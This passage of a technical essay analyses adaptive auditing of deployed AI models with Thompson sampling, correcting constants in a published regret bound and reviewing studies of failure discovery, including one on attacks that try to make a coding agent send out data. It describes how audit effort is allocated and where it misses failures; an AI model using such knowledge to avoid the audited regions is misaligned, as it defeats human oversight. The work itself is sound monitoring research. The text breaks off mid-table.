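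Merging works because some best plan includes either all three of the smallest stretch and its two neighbours, or none of them. Suppose the smallest weight belongs to a gap between two good stretches. A plan that includes only one of the good stretches would improve by continuing across the gap to the other. A plan that includes both but skips the gap could join them at a small loss, which frees one of its U stretches. Using the freed stretch to add a good one that was left out, or to cut a larger gap out of another part of the plan, would make up for the loss. A similar argument covers a small good stretch between two larger gaps.

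The argument requires the merged stretch to have the smallest weight of all the stretches, but the published procedure excludes the first and last stretches when choosing which one to merge. It can therefore return the wrong plan, even though Grant and colleagues present a proof that it is always optimal. With drawn rates of 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 1 and 6, it merges bins 6 to 8 and returns them together with bin 1, for a total weight of 5, while reading only bins 6 and 8 gives 6.

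To fix this, the auditors first discard any negative stretch at either end of the axis. They then repeatedly take the smallest remaining stretch, including those at the ends, and either merge it with its neighbours if it is in the middle or drop it along with the gap beside it if it is at an end. They stop when U positive stretches remain. In the first example, this gives the same plan as before.

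The running time grows no faster than K log K, where K is the number of bins, so a computer could easily handle thousands of bins. *Indexing Range Maximum-Sum Segment Queries with Offsets* cites a method by Bengtsson and Chen that takes time proportional to K. The problem is this easy only because a stretch has the same value whichever reviewer reads it. Grant proves that the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, when the value can depend in any way on who reads the stretch. The value could depend on the reviewer if members of an audit team specialise in different languages or kinds of harm.

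### A price is not a budget

The sensor model subtracts a penalty C for each unit of the axis and lets the draws determine the plan's length, but an audit team usually has a fixed number of hours. In the first round of the example, with no limit on stretches, each of the eight bins has a 32% chance of an audit. The plan would be empty about 5% of the time and include five or more bins about 7% of the time. A team with enough staff for two bins a week couldn't carry out a plan with five.

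The team could instead make the draws and then raise the penalty per bin until the plan fits its hours. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls replacing a limit with a penalty "fail-safe", because any plan it finds is the best for the number of bins it covers. Suppose the best plan at some penalty covers two bins. Any other plan with two bins has the same total penalty, so if it found more failures, it would have had a higher reward. But there may be budgets for which no penalty gives a plan of that size. The table shows this for the drawn rates 4, 1, 5, 2.5, 6, 0, 0 and 7, with at most two stretches.

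| Budget in bins | Best plan | Expected failures if the draws are true | Prices that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.88 | 6 to 7 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 1.63 | 3.75 to 6 |
| 3 | 4–5 and 8 | 1.94 | none |
| 4 | 3–5 and 8 | 2.56 | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 5 | 2–5 and 8 | 2.69 | none |
| 6 | 1–5 and 8 | 3.19 | 0 to 2.5 |

As the price falls past 3.75, the best plan jumps from two bins to four. The three-bin plan is not best at any price because, on a graph of expected failures against bins read, it lies below the straight line between the plans for two and four. A team with hours for three bins would therefore read only two, leaving a third of its hours unused and finding 16% fewer failures than it could by reading three. Jo and Köppl use the same geometry for single stretches that end at a fixed point, where only the stretches on the upper edge of such a graph can be best at some price. *A Note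 on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves a similar result for yes-or-no choices in general.

These gaps matter less if the team can move hours between weeks. At these rates, a team that alternates between reading two bins and four would use three bins' worth of hours per week on average and find 2.09 failures per week, more than under the best plan for exactly three. The gaps also disappear when there is no limit on stretches and every bin takes equally long to read, because the team then reads the bins with the highest draws until its hours run out.

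For a hard weekly limit of B bins in at most U stretches, the team can use dynamic programming, which builds the best plan one bin at a time from the best plans for the bins before it. Let R_k(b, u) be the most failures that a plan can find in the first k bins, according to the draws, if it reads b bins in u stretches and bin k is one of them. Let S_k(b, u) be the same when the plan skips bin k. If the drawn rate for bin k is ψ_k, then

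R_k(b, u) = ψ_k Δ + max{R_{k−1}(b − 1, u), S_{k−1}(b − 1, u − 1)}

S_k(b, u) = max{R_{k−1}(b, u), S_{k−1}(b, u)}

The first line either continues a stretch from the previous bin or starts a new one. The calculation starts from S₀(0, 0) = 0 and rules out every other starting value. After the last bin, the team takes the largest value with b ≤ B and u ≤ U and traces back the choices that led to it. With a budget of three bins and two stretches, this method finds the plan of bins 4, 5 and 8, which no price could produce.

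The number of steps is proportional to K × B × U, so 64 bins, a budget of 20 and four stretches need only about 10,000 small steps. If some bins take longer to read, as they would if the axis were conversation length, the team can count b in hours instead of bins. It can also subtract a fixed charge for each new stretch to account for the time needed to brief a reviewer. *Sensing Cox Processes via Posterior Sampling and Positive Bases* allows for a fixed charge of this kind, and its algorithm runs until all rounds together use up a total budget.

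A fixed budget also changes how much the team explores, because a bin's draw now has to exceed the other bins' draws instead of the threshold C. Suppose the team can read only one bin a week and the draw for bin 7 is 8. A bin with eight blank audits would then need a draw above 8, and the chance of that is about 1 in 64,000, compared with 1 in 123 for a draw above a threshold of 3. With hours for three bins, the team would read bin 7 and the two bins with the next highest draws, even if both draws were below 3. The team should keep the prior fixed when it adjusts C to fit its hours, because a prior based on C would change every week with the workload.

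The earlier perimeter model represents limited hours with a fixed number of searchers rather than a penalty on searching, and a searcher who covers more cells is less likely to detect the events in each one. Similarly, a reviewer who divides a week evenly among four bins reads a quarter as much from each as they would by spending the week on one. The number of failures found then depends on the average failure rate across those bins, so the reviewer would find the most by staying in the bin with the highest rate. Grant and colleagues note that the best plan may well give each searcher a single cell.

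With heavy traffic, an audit team could even have every reviewer read from the same bin. Auditors read only a sample of each bin, so another 125 conversations from bin 7 would produce another failure on average, whereas in the sensor model a second sensor in a bin would add nothing because the first already detects every event there. To allow this, the team could divide its week into batches of 125 conversations, make a new set of draws for each batch and read from the bin with the highest draw. Most batches would go to the bin that looked worst, and the rest would go to bins that might be worse.

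## How much the method loses while it learns

Thompson sampling sometimes sends reviewers to bins that are not worth reading and sometimes leaves out bins that are. Regret is the total reward lost in this way. In the example, the best plan earns 0.625 failures per round, so the regret per round is 0.625 for a team that reads nothing and 2.125 for a team that sweeps the whole axis. Real auditors can't calculate their regret because they don't know the true rates, but a proof can bound it in advance for a wide range of rates.

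### Bayesian regret

Grant and colleagues prove such a limit for the Bayesian regret over T rounds,

BReg(T) = Σ E[r(A*) − r(A_t)], summed from t = 1 to T

where A* is the best plan, with stretches that may start and end anywhere on the axis, and A_t is the plan the auditors choose in round t. The E stands for an average over the failures that happen to occur, over the random draws and over all the failure-rate curves that the prior allows. Without the average over curves, the result is the frequentist regret, which Grant and Leslie (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling for Smoother-than-Lipschitz Bandits*, define for a single fixed curve.

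An audit team has one model and therefore one curve, which may produce more regret than average. A low average still limits how often regret is high. Since regret is never negative, at most 10% of curves, weighted by the prior, can produce more than ten times the average regret.

This protection depends on the prior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) shows that if the true curves come from a different distribution, the limit on the Bayesian regret is multiplied by the highest ratio of the true probability density to the prior's. With independent bins, the bins' ratios multiply. If the ratio reaches 1.5 in every bin, the limit rises about 26-fold with eight bins and 660-fold with sixteen. So the limit gives a team little assurance if its prior is slightly wrong in every bin.

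### The theorem

Grant and colleagues assume that the number of bins in round t is between K̲t^(1/3) and K̄t^(1/3), where K̲ and K̄ are fixed numbers. A team that starts with eight bins and follows their doubling schedule has K̄ = 8 and K̲ = 4. With U stretches and audit price C, their theorem is

BReg(T) ≤ 4K̄(ln(T+1) ln T + 2λ_max) T^(1/3) + (CU/K̲ + √(24K̄λ_max ln T)) T^(2/3)

For large T, the second part dominates. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the limit on total loss is proportional to T^(2/3), so the limit on average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/3). Halving that limit takes about eight times as many rounds.

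The proof splits the regret into two parts. Auditors lose something because their plans consist of whole bins, and they lose more because they don't know the rates.

### The loss from coarse bins

Even auditors who knew every rate would lose some reward by reading whole bins. If the best stretch ends in the middle of a bin and the auditors read that whole bin, they read at most one bin's width too much and lose at most C per extra unit of the axis. Each stretch has two ends, so the loss in round t is at most 2CU/K_t, where K_t is the number of bins.

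Since K_t is at least K̲t^(1/3), the total over T rounds is at most 2CU/K̲ times the sum of t^(−1/3). That sum is at most 1.5 T^(2/3), which gives

(3CU/K̲) T^(2/3)

This is three times the term in the theorem. In their appendix, Grant and colleagues use the bin width from the final round for every round, although the early bins are much wider, and they also omit the factor of two.

### The loss from uncertain rates

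The rest of the regret is the gap between the chosen plan A_t and A*_t, the best plan made of whole bins. This gap is hard to analyse directly because each plan depends on random draws and on everything the auditors found earlier. Russo and Van Roy avoid this difficulty by using the matching property of Thompson sampling.

Take any score Q_t(A) for plans that depends only on the records before round t. Given those records, the chosen plan and the best plan have the same distribution, so their scores have the same average. Adding one score and subtracting the other therefore changes nothing on average:

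E[r(A*_t) − r(A_t)] = E[r(A*_t) − Q_t(A*_t)] + E[Q_t(A_t) − r(A_t)]

Let the score be an optimistic estimate of a plan's reward, as in an upper-confidence rule. The first term on the right is then positive only if the score underestimates the best plan, which rarely happens. The second term is the amount by which the score overestimates the plan the auditors follow. This loss can't stay large, because each time the auditors read a bin, they learn more about it and the overestimate shrinks. The auditors never calculate the score, which is used only in the proof.

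Grant and colleagues build the score from the same confidence margins as their upper-confidence rule. The main part of a bin's margin after j audits is proportional to 1/√j, so the total loss depends on the sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 and so on. After T audits this sum is close to 2√T, but Grant and colleagues take it to be √T. For 100 audits, the sum is 18.6, while √T gives 10. Russo and Van Roy use the correct factor of two when they bound the same sum.

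A smaller error in the theorem is the use of ln(T+1) in place of the sum of 1/j, which is slightly larger. The table shows the effect of all three corrections.

| Source of the loss | Term in the theorem | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bins | (CU/K̲) T^(2/3) | (3CU/K̲) T^(2/3) |
| Uncertain rates, main part | √(24K̄λ_max ln T) T^(2/3) | 2√(24K̄λ_max ln T) T^(2/3) |
| Uncertain rates, smaller part | 4K̄ ln T ln(T+1) T^(1/3) | 4K̄ ln T (1 + ln T) T^(1/3) |
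| Rates outside the margins | 8K̄λ_max T^(1/3) | unchanged |

None of this changes the order of the limit, which is still T^(2/3) apart from logarithms. Grant's thesis repeats the theorem with the original constants and proof steps.

The proof also has a gap that new constants can't fix. The matching property is exact only if the draws in every round come from the posterior of a single fixed prior. Splitting a bin changes the prior, because each half gets the full prior again and the average of the two halves has a narrower prior than the original bin had. Grant and colleagues don't account for this. Keeping the number of bins fixed would avoid the problem, but then the loss from coarse bins would never shrink. The order of the limit may well hold under a more careful proof, since a team following the cube-root schedule splits its bins only three times in the first 1,000 rounds.

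### Whether another method could do better

The order T^(2/3) comes from balancing the two losses. With K bins, coarse bins cause a loss proportional to T/K, and uncertain rates cause a loss proportional to √(KT). As K grows, the first loss falls and the second rises. They are of the same order when K is proportional to T^(1/3), which makes both proportional to T^(2/3).

Kleinberg, in *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem*, proves that no method can beat this order in the worst case of the usual continuum-armed bandit. In that problem, the player sees only the loss at the point they choose, and the average loss can change only at a limited rate along the line.

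*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) contains a simple version of the argument, with rewards instead of losses. The average reward is one half everywhere on the line except at a small bump in one of K intervals. Because the slope is limited, the bump can be only about 1/K high. Distinguishing a gain that small from noise takes about K² tries per interval, so searching all K intervals takes about K³. If K is slightly larger than T^(1/3), the T rounds run out before the player finds the bump. The player therefore loses about T^(−1/3) in most rounds, or about T^(2/3) in total.

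This lower limit doesn't strictly apply to auditing. Grant and colleagues write that no lower limit is available for their problem. They note that, unlike in Kleinberg's problem, the number of failures in a round has no upper limit and a plan with U stretches has 2U endpoints instead of one. Auditing should also be easier because auditors see where each failure occurred. A single sweep gives them information about all K intervals, while Kleinberg's player has to test them one by one.

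The lower limit on the loss also depends on the shape of the reward. An audit plan's reward is an area under a curve. As the auditors move the end of a stretch, the reward's slope is λ(x) − C, which changes gradually if the failure rate is continuous, so the reward cannot have a pointed bump. Grant and Leslie explain that the usual proof fails for such smooth rewards, and they instead prove a lower limit of order T^(3/5) for rewards whose slope changes at a limited rate.

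The auditors also lose less to coarse bins when the failure rate is smooth. A continuous failure rate must equal C at the end of the best stretch, since otherwise moving the end would improve the plan. If the rate changes by at most L per unit of the axis, reading on to the edge of the bin loses at most L/(2K²), compared with up to C/K before. The two losses then balance when K is proportional to T^(1/5), and the regret limit falls to order T^(3/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. The cube-root schedule may add bins faster than the auditors need for smooth failure rates. If automatic blocking makes the failure rate drop suddenly, this argument fails and the original balance applies.

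*Filtered Poisson Process Bandit on a Continuum* (Grant and Szechtman, 2020) studies a problem closer to auditing. A searcher sweeps from the start of a line to a chosen point and sees the position of each detected event. Grant and Szechtman prove a lower limit on the loss of order T^(2/3) and give an upper-confidence rule that matches it up to a logarithmic factor. But the proof requires the chance of detecting an event to fall as the sweep gets longer. In the sensor model, detection is certain at any length, so the result does not carry over.

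It is also unclear whether Thompson sampling is the best method for these problems. When the player sees a single reward per round and the reward has limited steepness, the best upper bound Grant and Leslie could prove on its total loss grows as T^(5/6), well above the T^(2/3) that other methods achieve. They can't tell whether their proof is too loose or the method explores too little when it can choose any point on the line. The methods known to achieve T^(2/3) generally restrict the player to a small set of options at first and add more later. An audit team that starts with a few wide bins does much the same.

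Worst cases may not matter much in practice. Kleinberg describes a result by Eric Cope that the total loss over T rounds grows only as √T when the cost function has one best point and rises quickly enough away from it. Kleinberg thinks this condition probably covers most cases of practical interest.

### When the limit becomes informative

The auditors' regret can't be more than λ_max per round, whatever they do, as long as C is below λ_max. The theorem is useful only once its limit is lower than λ_max × T. For the main term, with the original constant, this happens when

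T > (24K̄ ln T / λ_max)^(3/2)

If K̄ and λ_max are both 1, T has to be about 2,600 rounds, or fifty years of weekly audits. The running example gives the same figure because it starts with eight bins and has a highest rate of 8, and only the ratio of K̄ to λ_max matters. Restoring the missing factor of two raises the figure to about 31,000 rounds, or six hundred years. If failures are rarer, T must be longer still. With λ_max at 0.1 and K̄ at 1, even the original constant gives more than 150,000 rounds.

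The other terms are also large at first. For the running example with two stretches, the full theorem limits first-year regret to about 4,900 failures, but even the worst possible plan, reading every bin except bin 7 each week, would lose only 143.

The theorem can't help an audit team decide whether to use the method. It shows that the average loss per round eventually shrinks to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss will shrink while an AI model is still in use.

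A weak limit doesn't show that the method performs badly. Grant and colleagues had to cover every failure rate up to λ_max, and they added up the confidence margins as if the auditors read every bin in every round. As calculated earlier, Thompson sampling audits a bin that never produces a failure only about five times in the first year. Seven such bins would add a loss of about 13 failures to whatever the auditors lost before they settled on bin 7. Russo and Van Roy stress that Thompson sampling's performance doesn't depend on the confidence margins used to analyse it. A better proof could lower the limit without any change to the method.

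### How it compared with other rules in simulation

Grant and colleagues tested the method against three other rules on simulated events. They chose a rate with two peaks,

λ(x) = max(0.001, 15 sin(10x) / (√(10x+1) + x))

The first peak is almost 9 and the second is about 4, with almost no events between them. The penalty C was 2 and there were two sensors, so the best plan was to cover one stretch around each peak, from 0.013 to 0.280 and from 0.675 to 0.882. Each rule ran ten times for 1,000 rounds, starting with 16 bins and ending with 128.

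Thompson sampling consistently had the lowest regret. The original upper-confidence rule had the highest, even though Grant and colleagues gave it the true maximum rate as its λ_max, the most favourable choice. After 900 rounds, its optimistic estimates for places where events were very rare were still close to the rate that would justify coverage, so it kept covering them.

The modified upper-confidence rule, which replaces λ_max with each bin's own average, came between the two. Its average regret was similar to that of the ε-greedy rule, which explored in 1% of rounds. The ε-greedy results varied the most from run to run. The rule tended to cover less than the best stretches and could correct this only in its rare exploratory rounds. Grant and colleagues note that exploring more often would make it more consistent but increase its regret. They report results only for this value of ε, so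 a better-tuned version might have come closer to Thompson sampling.

The results support a ranking but not an estimate of how much a team would save, because the chart of total regret in Grant's thesis seems to use a different scale from the formula. The chart's axis runs to 3,500. With this rate and price, every plan would lose less than 3 per round, or 3,000 in total, and sweeping the whole line every time would lose only about 1,000.

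The ranking also comes from a single curve. Grant and colleagues tried the rules on a second one, the one-peaked rate from their test of bin schedules, but found that problem too easy to be informative. If failures were concentrated in one obvious part of the axis, an audit team might do about as well with a simpler rule. The comparison left out a rule many teams would probably try first, which is to sweep the whole axis every few months and read the worst bins between sweeps.

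The simulated problem was much easier than auditing is likely to be. A full sweep found about 2.6 events on average, so Thompson sampling had more than 2,000 events to learn from in each run. The events followed a Poisson process, as the method assumes, and the sensors detected every event they covered. The rate also stayed the same for all 1,000 rounds. With weekly audits, that many rounds would take 19 years, and a developer would probably replace the model many times in that period.

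## Tests of adaptive auditing on recorded AI failures

Grant and colleagues tested their method on simulated events, and nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on AI failures. Of the studies that come closest, some use Thompson sampling to choose an AI model's next test case, and others compare ways of dividing a fixed number of checks among groups of outputs.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has the most similar layout. It sorts GPT-5.5's outputs into five equal bins on a scale from 0 to 1, merges bins with fewer than 25 outputs, and simulates audits that divide a budget among the bins evenly, in proportion to their size, or adaptively. But these audits are meant to estimate the model's accuracy, so they learn the most from bins that mix right and wrong outputs, while an auditor looking for failures wants bins where most outputs are wrong.

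Outside AI, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that sorts claims into groups and uses Thompson sampling to decide which group to investigate. The simulations suggest that this method can be inefficient at learning fraud rates where fraud is uncommon. That inefficiency matters more for showing that a group of claims is free of fraud than for catching fraud.

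### Replaying an airline agent's failures

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested Thompson sampling on an AI agent that handles requests from airline customers. The 70 scenarios, 50 from the public benchmark τ-bench and 20 of their own, involved tasks such as booking, cancelling and changing flights. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. Each scenario ran 6 to 17 times, for 824 trials in total. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the booking system did not match a reference solution.

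A failure was worth 5 points if the scenario called for an irreversible action, 4 if it called for a change involving payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change and 1 for a request that only needed information. The evaluator knew these weights before running any trials. The goal was to score as many points as possible in a fixed number of trials.

The Thompson sampling rule gives each scenario a Beta distribution over its probability of failure. The Beta distribution is used for yes-or-no outcomes as the Gamma distribution is used for rates in the histogram. Each scenario's Beta distribution starts flat, then each failure adds one to its first parameter and each success adds one to its second. Before each trial, the rule draws a probability from every scenario's distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's weight and runs the scenario with the highest product.

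A second version also uses 17 features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. After every trial, it fits a logistic regression (a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) to all the results so far. The model's prediction for a scenario counts as much as two extra trials of that scenario.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared these rules with four others. The uniform rule takes the scenarios in turn, and the random rule picks them at random. Two ε-greedy rules pick a scenario at random in 10% of trials. In the rest, one picks the scenario with the highest average failure rate, and the other picks the one with the highest average failure rate multiplied by its weight. As an upper limit, they calculated the score of an oracle that is given every recorded outcome in advance and picks the failures worth the most points.

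The researchers shuffled the recorded trials of each scenario and revealed the next one whenever a rule chose that scenario, rather than running the agent again for each rule. They repeated this 30 times, using the same 30 shuffles for every rule. The table shows the average score as a share of the oracle's.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
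| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| ε-greedy, failure rate only | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| ε-greedy, weighted | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features scored 215.4 points, about 3.5 times the uniform rule's 62.2. The weighted ε-greedy rule, which keeps a running average for each scenario and multiplies it by a weight, scored 205.3, slightly more than Thompson sampling without features. At this budget, the simpler rule therefore achieved almost all of the gain over uniform sampling.

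The oracle is a stricter standard than the best plan in the definition of regret because it uses the outcome of each trial in advance, not just the failure rates. Even a rule given every scenario's true failure rate would score below 100% until the failures began to run out.

### Where the gain came from

The features added 10.9 points at 50 trials and 9.7 at 100, but made no detectable difference at larger budgets. When the rule has tried few scenarios, the regression is its only source of information about the others, and it matters less as each scenario accumulates its own results. Removing the four features that determine the weights lowered the score at 50 trials only from 215.4 to 213.9, so the features provided information beyond the weights.

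Drawing from the posterior helped most in the later trials. Thompson sampling with features beat the weighted ε-greedy rule by 10.1 points at 50 trials. The two methods did not clearly differ between 100 and 200 trials, but Thompson sampling led by 76.1 points at 300 and 45.8 at 500. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute the lead to the ε-greedy rule's fixed rate of exploration, which amounts to about 30 random choices over 300 trials.

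Statistical tests of these comparisons give p-values below one in ten million at 300 and 500 trials, but all 30 replays use the same 824 trials in different orders. The tests therefore show that trial order does not explain the differences, but they do not show whether the same differences would appear with other scenarios or another model.

At 700 trials, the advantage over the uniform rule had mostly disappeared because the failures were running out. Of the 70 scenarios, 24 never failed. Thompson sampling with features spent 2.8% of its first 50 trials on those 24, but 23.4% of its first 700, because by then it had used nearly all the trials of the other 46. It scored 4.3 points per trial in the first 50 trials and about 0.4 per trial between 300 and 700.

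The gain shrinks because the set of recordings is fixed, so the decline isn't evidence that adaptive auditing stops being useful after a while. Auditors of a deployed model would not run into this limit, because a bad bin receives new conversations every week.

### How common the failures were

Failures were very common in this test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report each rule's total cost and failures per dollar, which multiply to give the number of failures. The uniform rule found 211 failures per dollar over 700 trials costing $1.383, or about 292 failures (42% of its trials). Thompson sampling with features found 650 failures per dollar over only 50 trials costing $0.067, or about 44 failures (87% of its trials).

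When 42% of trials fail, even a perfect rule can find only about 2.4 times as many failures as a uniform one. The ratio of 3.5 exceeds this limit because it weights failures by seriousness. At 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features found about twice as many failures as the uniform rule, and its failures were worth 4.9 points on average, compared with 2.9. A team that considers all failures equally serious could therefore expect to find about twice as many failures with these data. The unweighted ε-greedy rule found about 42 failures in 50 trials, only two fewer than Thompson sampling with features.

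Learning is also easy when failures are common. The costs imply about 350 failures, and the 46 scenarios that ever failed had roughly 550 trials, so nearly two thirds of those trials failed. A single trial of such a scenario would miss the problem about 36% of the time on average. An audit of bin 7 in the running example misses its failures about as often (37% of the time), but it takes 125 conversations. One trial in the airline test was therefore about as informative as a whole audit in the example.

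### What a replay leaves out

All 824 trials in the replay come from the same version of GPT-4o, and the method assumes that their order does not matter. A developer who updates a model every few weeks would need to know how quickly a rule detects that an old record no longer applies, and replaying shuffled recordings of a fixed model can't show this.

The inputs are also fixed. The rules choose among 70 prewritten scenarios, but users of a deployed agent make requests that no scenario covers. An audit rule can direct reviewers to an unanticipated kind of failure only if the conversations containing that failure are among those it can choose.

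The rules also receive a definite label for every trial, with no reviewer who might misread what happened. But labels can be badly wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested attacks that try to make a coding agent send out data during an ordinary task. For one family of attacks, an automated judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, although the agents had run no network commands and had only described what the malicious script would do. A rule that learned from this judge would keep choosing these attacks because of failures that had not happened.

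The airline rules pick one scenario at a time, and unlike points on an axis, scenarios do not lie between one another. The test therefore cannot show how wide the bins should be, when to split them or how to choose continuous stretches for several reviewers. It also has a fixed number of trials instead of an audit price.

What counts as a discovery also differs. The airline score rises with every failure, even when the same scenario has failed before. No scenario has more than 17 trials, so 50 trials must cover at least three scenarios, but they need not cover many more. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. Developers may learn much less from the tenth wrongly cancelled booking than from the first.

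The replay costs cover only the simulated customer, which is why 50 trials cost less than ten cents under most of the rules. They leave out the agent's own computing, and no one had to read the results. Including the cost of human review could easily change the comparison if failed conversations take longer to judge than successful ones.

### Prompts that have not failed yet

Auditors often have to choose where to test further among places where they have found no failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied this choice with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They collected five responses to each prompt from two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and excluded the prompts that produced a failure. In a separate run, they collected 150 responses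 per prompt to find out which of the remaining prompts could also fail.

For Qwen, 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in five responses (16.0%) produced at least one in the longer run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 did (3.8%). The share of unsafe responses hardly changed between the two runs, staying close to 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail on Qwen and most of those on Gemma.

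Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-response results to predict failure from a prompt's wording and meaning, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For each prediction, they excluded from training the results for that prompt and for others with the same intent. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth later failed, 2.54 times the rate for prompts chosen at random. For Gemma, 7.1% later failed, 1.87 times the random rate.

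At 150 responses per prompt, testing the top tenth of prompts took about 370 responses for each newly exposed prompt on Qwen, compared with about 930 when prompts were chosen at random. On Gemma, it took about 2,100, compared with about 3,900 at random. However, the top tenth contained only a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures and a fifth of Gemma's.

The basic Bayesian histogram could not have produced this ranking, because it would treat all prompts with five clean responses alike. The useful information came from other prompts. Ranking each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed gave 2.40 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma, nearly as good as the classifier. This supports sharing information between neighbours, as the linked histogram does, provided that neighbours on the axis are alike.

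A single number may not capture that likeness. Broadwater and Broadwater also ranked the prompts by length, which would be an easy axis to use. Testing the longest prompts first found 1.64 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Gemma, but only 0.82 times as many for Qwen. An axis that works for one model can do worse than random choice for another, so an audit team should check its axis again when it replaces the model.

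This was a one-off ranking, not a bandit, since results from the longer run never changed which prompts came next. The labels are also uncertain because GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of a sample of 200. One wrong label among 150 responses is enough to make a safe prompt count as a hidden failure.

A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, had too few failures to support a firm conclusion. With a safety instruction in place, 309 of its prompts passed the first five responses, and only two of those failed in the next 20, by the same definition of failure. The top tenth of the ranking contained one of the two, which is nearly five times the rate expected from random selection but depends on a single prompt.

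### When an even spread does as well

In these tests, directing checks towards likely failures helped most when failure rates differed widely and the budget was too small to test everything thoroughly. Spreading checks evenly can work as well when the options have similar failure rates, or when the goal is to compare them.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many prompts in a benchmark a model handles reliably, for example by passing more than 90% of the time. They kept a Beta distribution for each prompt and, at each step, ran the prompt they expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number. One version calculated the expected reduction from the posterior means, and another used Thompson sampling. They compared both with a round-robin that runs every prompt equally often.

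The greedy version, which is based on means, needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than round-robin on two agent benchmarks. One has 15 household tasks in a text simulation, and the other has 27 questions that require web searches. The greedy version needed less than half as many runs as round-robin on a benchmark that compares two models' answers to 80 prompts.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, neither version saved any runs. The goal was to find how many requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time, and it refused nearly all of them almost every time. Confirming such a high rate takes many runs for every request, so prioritizing some requests over others didn't help. When Kher and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80% or less, a few runs were enough to classify most requests, and the greedy version saved 54% to 84% of runs.

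The greedy version's advantage over round-robin depends on what error is measured against. Kher and colleagues used the estimate they would have reached with every stored run. By that measure, after an average of ten runs per prompt, round-robin's error was more than three times the greedy version's on both agent benchmarks. Measured against a simple count of the prompts whose recorded pass rate was above the threshold, round-robin's error was only 11% higher on the web questions and 2% higher on the household tasks. That count is itself unreliable with 20 stored runs per prompt, so the true advantage on these two benchmarks is hard to determine.

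The greedy version did slightly better than Thompson sampling, but this is not a good reason for audit teams to choose prompts by their average results alone. Kher and colleagues reward a run for reducing uncertainty, so even a greedy rule tends to pick prompts whose results are uncertain. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a similar principle for human audits, making them more likely where the errors of an automated score vary most. When the reward is the number of failures found, a greedy rule has no built-in preference for uncertain prompts.

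Saban's *FailureScope* compares two ways of dividing tests among groups, neither of which adapts to the results. Saban sorted 1,253 tasks, each failed by at least one leading model, into 25 clusters, mainly by which of 18 models failed each task. The aim was to rank a model's weaknesses across the clusters using a small number of tasks. A score of 1 means the estimated ranking matches the true one, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

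| Number of tasks | Proportional to cluster size | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The proportional method first tries to give each cluster at least three tasks, then divides the rest in proportion to cluster size. With 25 tasks, the uniform method gives each cluster about one, which Saban considers too few to estimate a failure rate. With 100 or more tasks, the uniform method does slightly better because it doesn't neglect small clusters.

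The results for the smallest budgets call for caution. With 10 tasks, only three clusters can get three tasks each, so a score of 0.94 can hardly mean that the method ranked all 25 clusters. Saban also built the clusters in this comparison from data that included the model under test. When he built them without that model, the proportional method scored 0.33 with 10 tasks and 0.81 with 50.

In that stricter test, two rules that choose the most informative individual tasks both scored 0.00 with 10 tasks, but 0.94 and 1.00 with 500. The cluster-based method reached only 0.82 with 500. In the airline replay, by contrast, adaptive rules had their largest advantage at the smallest budget. A tester can score well in the airline replay by returning to a few bad scenarios, but ranking 25 clusters requires trying most of them. An audit team that wants to compare bins as well as find failures could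 first audit every bin a minimum number of times, then use Thompson sampling to allocate the remaining audits.

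## What the measured failure rate mixes together

Unlike the testers in the airline replay, auditors of a deployed model can't choose how many inputs of each kind arrive, and they can miss a failure in a conversation they read. The rate that auditors measure at point x on the axis is therefore a product of three factors:

measured rate = v(x) × p(x) × d(x)

Here v(x) is the traffic, the number of inputs per unit of the axis in one round, p(x) is the probability that an input at x fails, and d(x) is the detection probability. The true failure rate λ(x) is v(x) × p(x). Grant and colleagues assume in their sensor model that sensors detect every event in the stretches they cover, so d(x) is always 1 and the measured rate equals λ(x). They leave imperfect observation to future work.

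### Two bins with the same rate

Suppose the auditors of a small chatbot use a raw risk score as their axis, so some bins receive far more traffic than others. They read every conversation in the bins they choose.

| | Bin 2 | Bin 7 |
|---|---|---|
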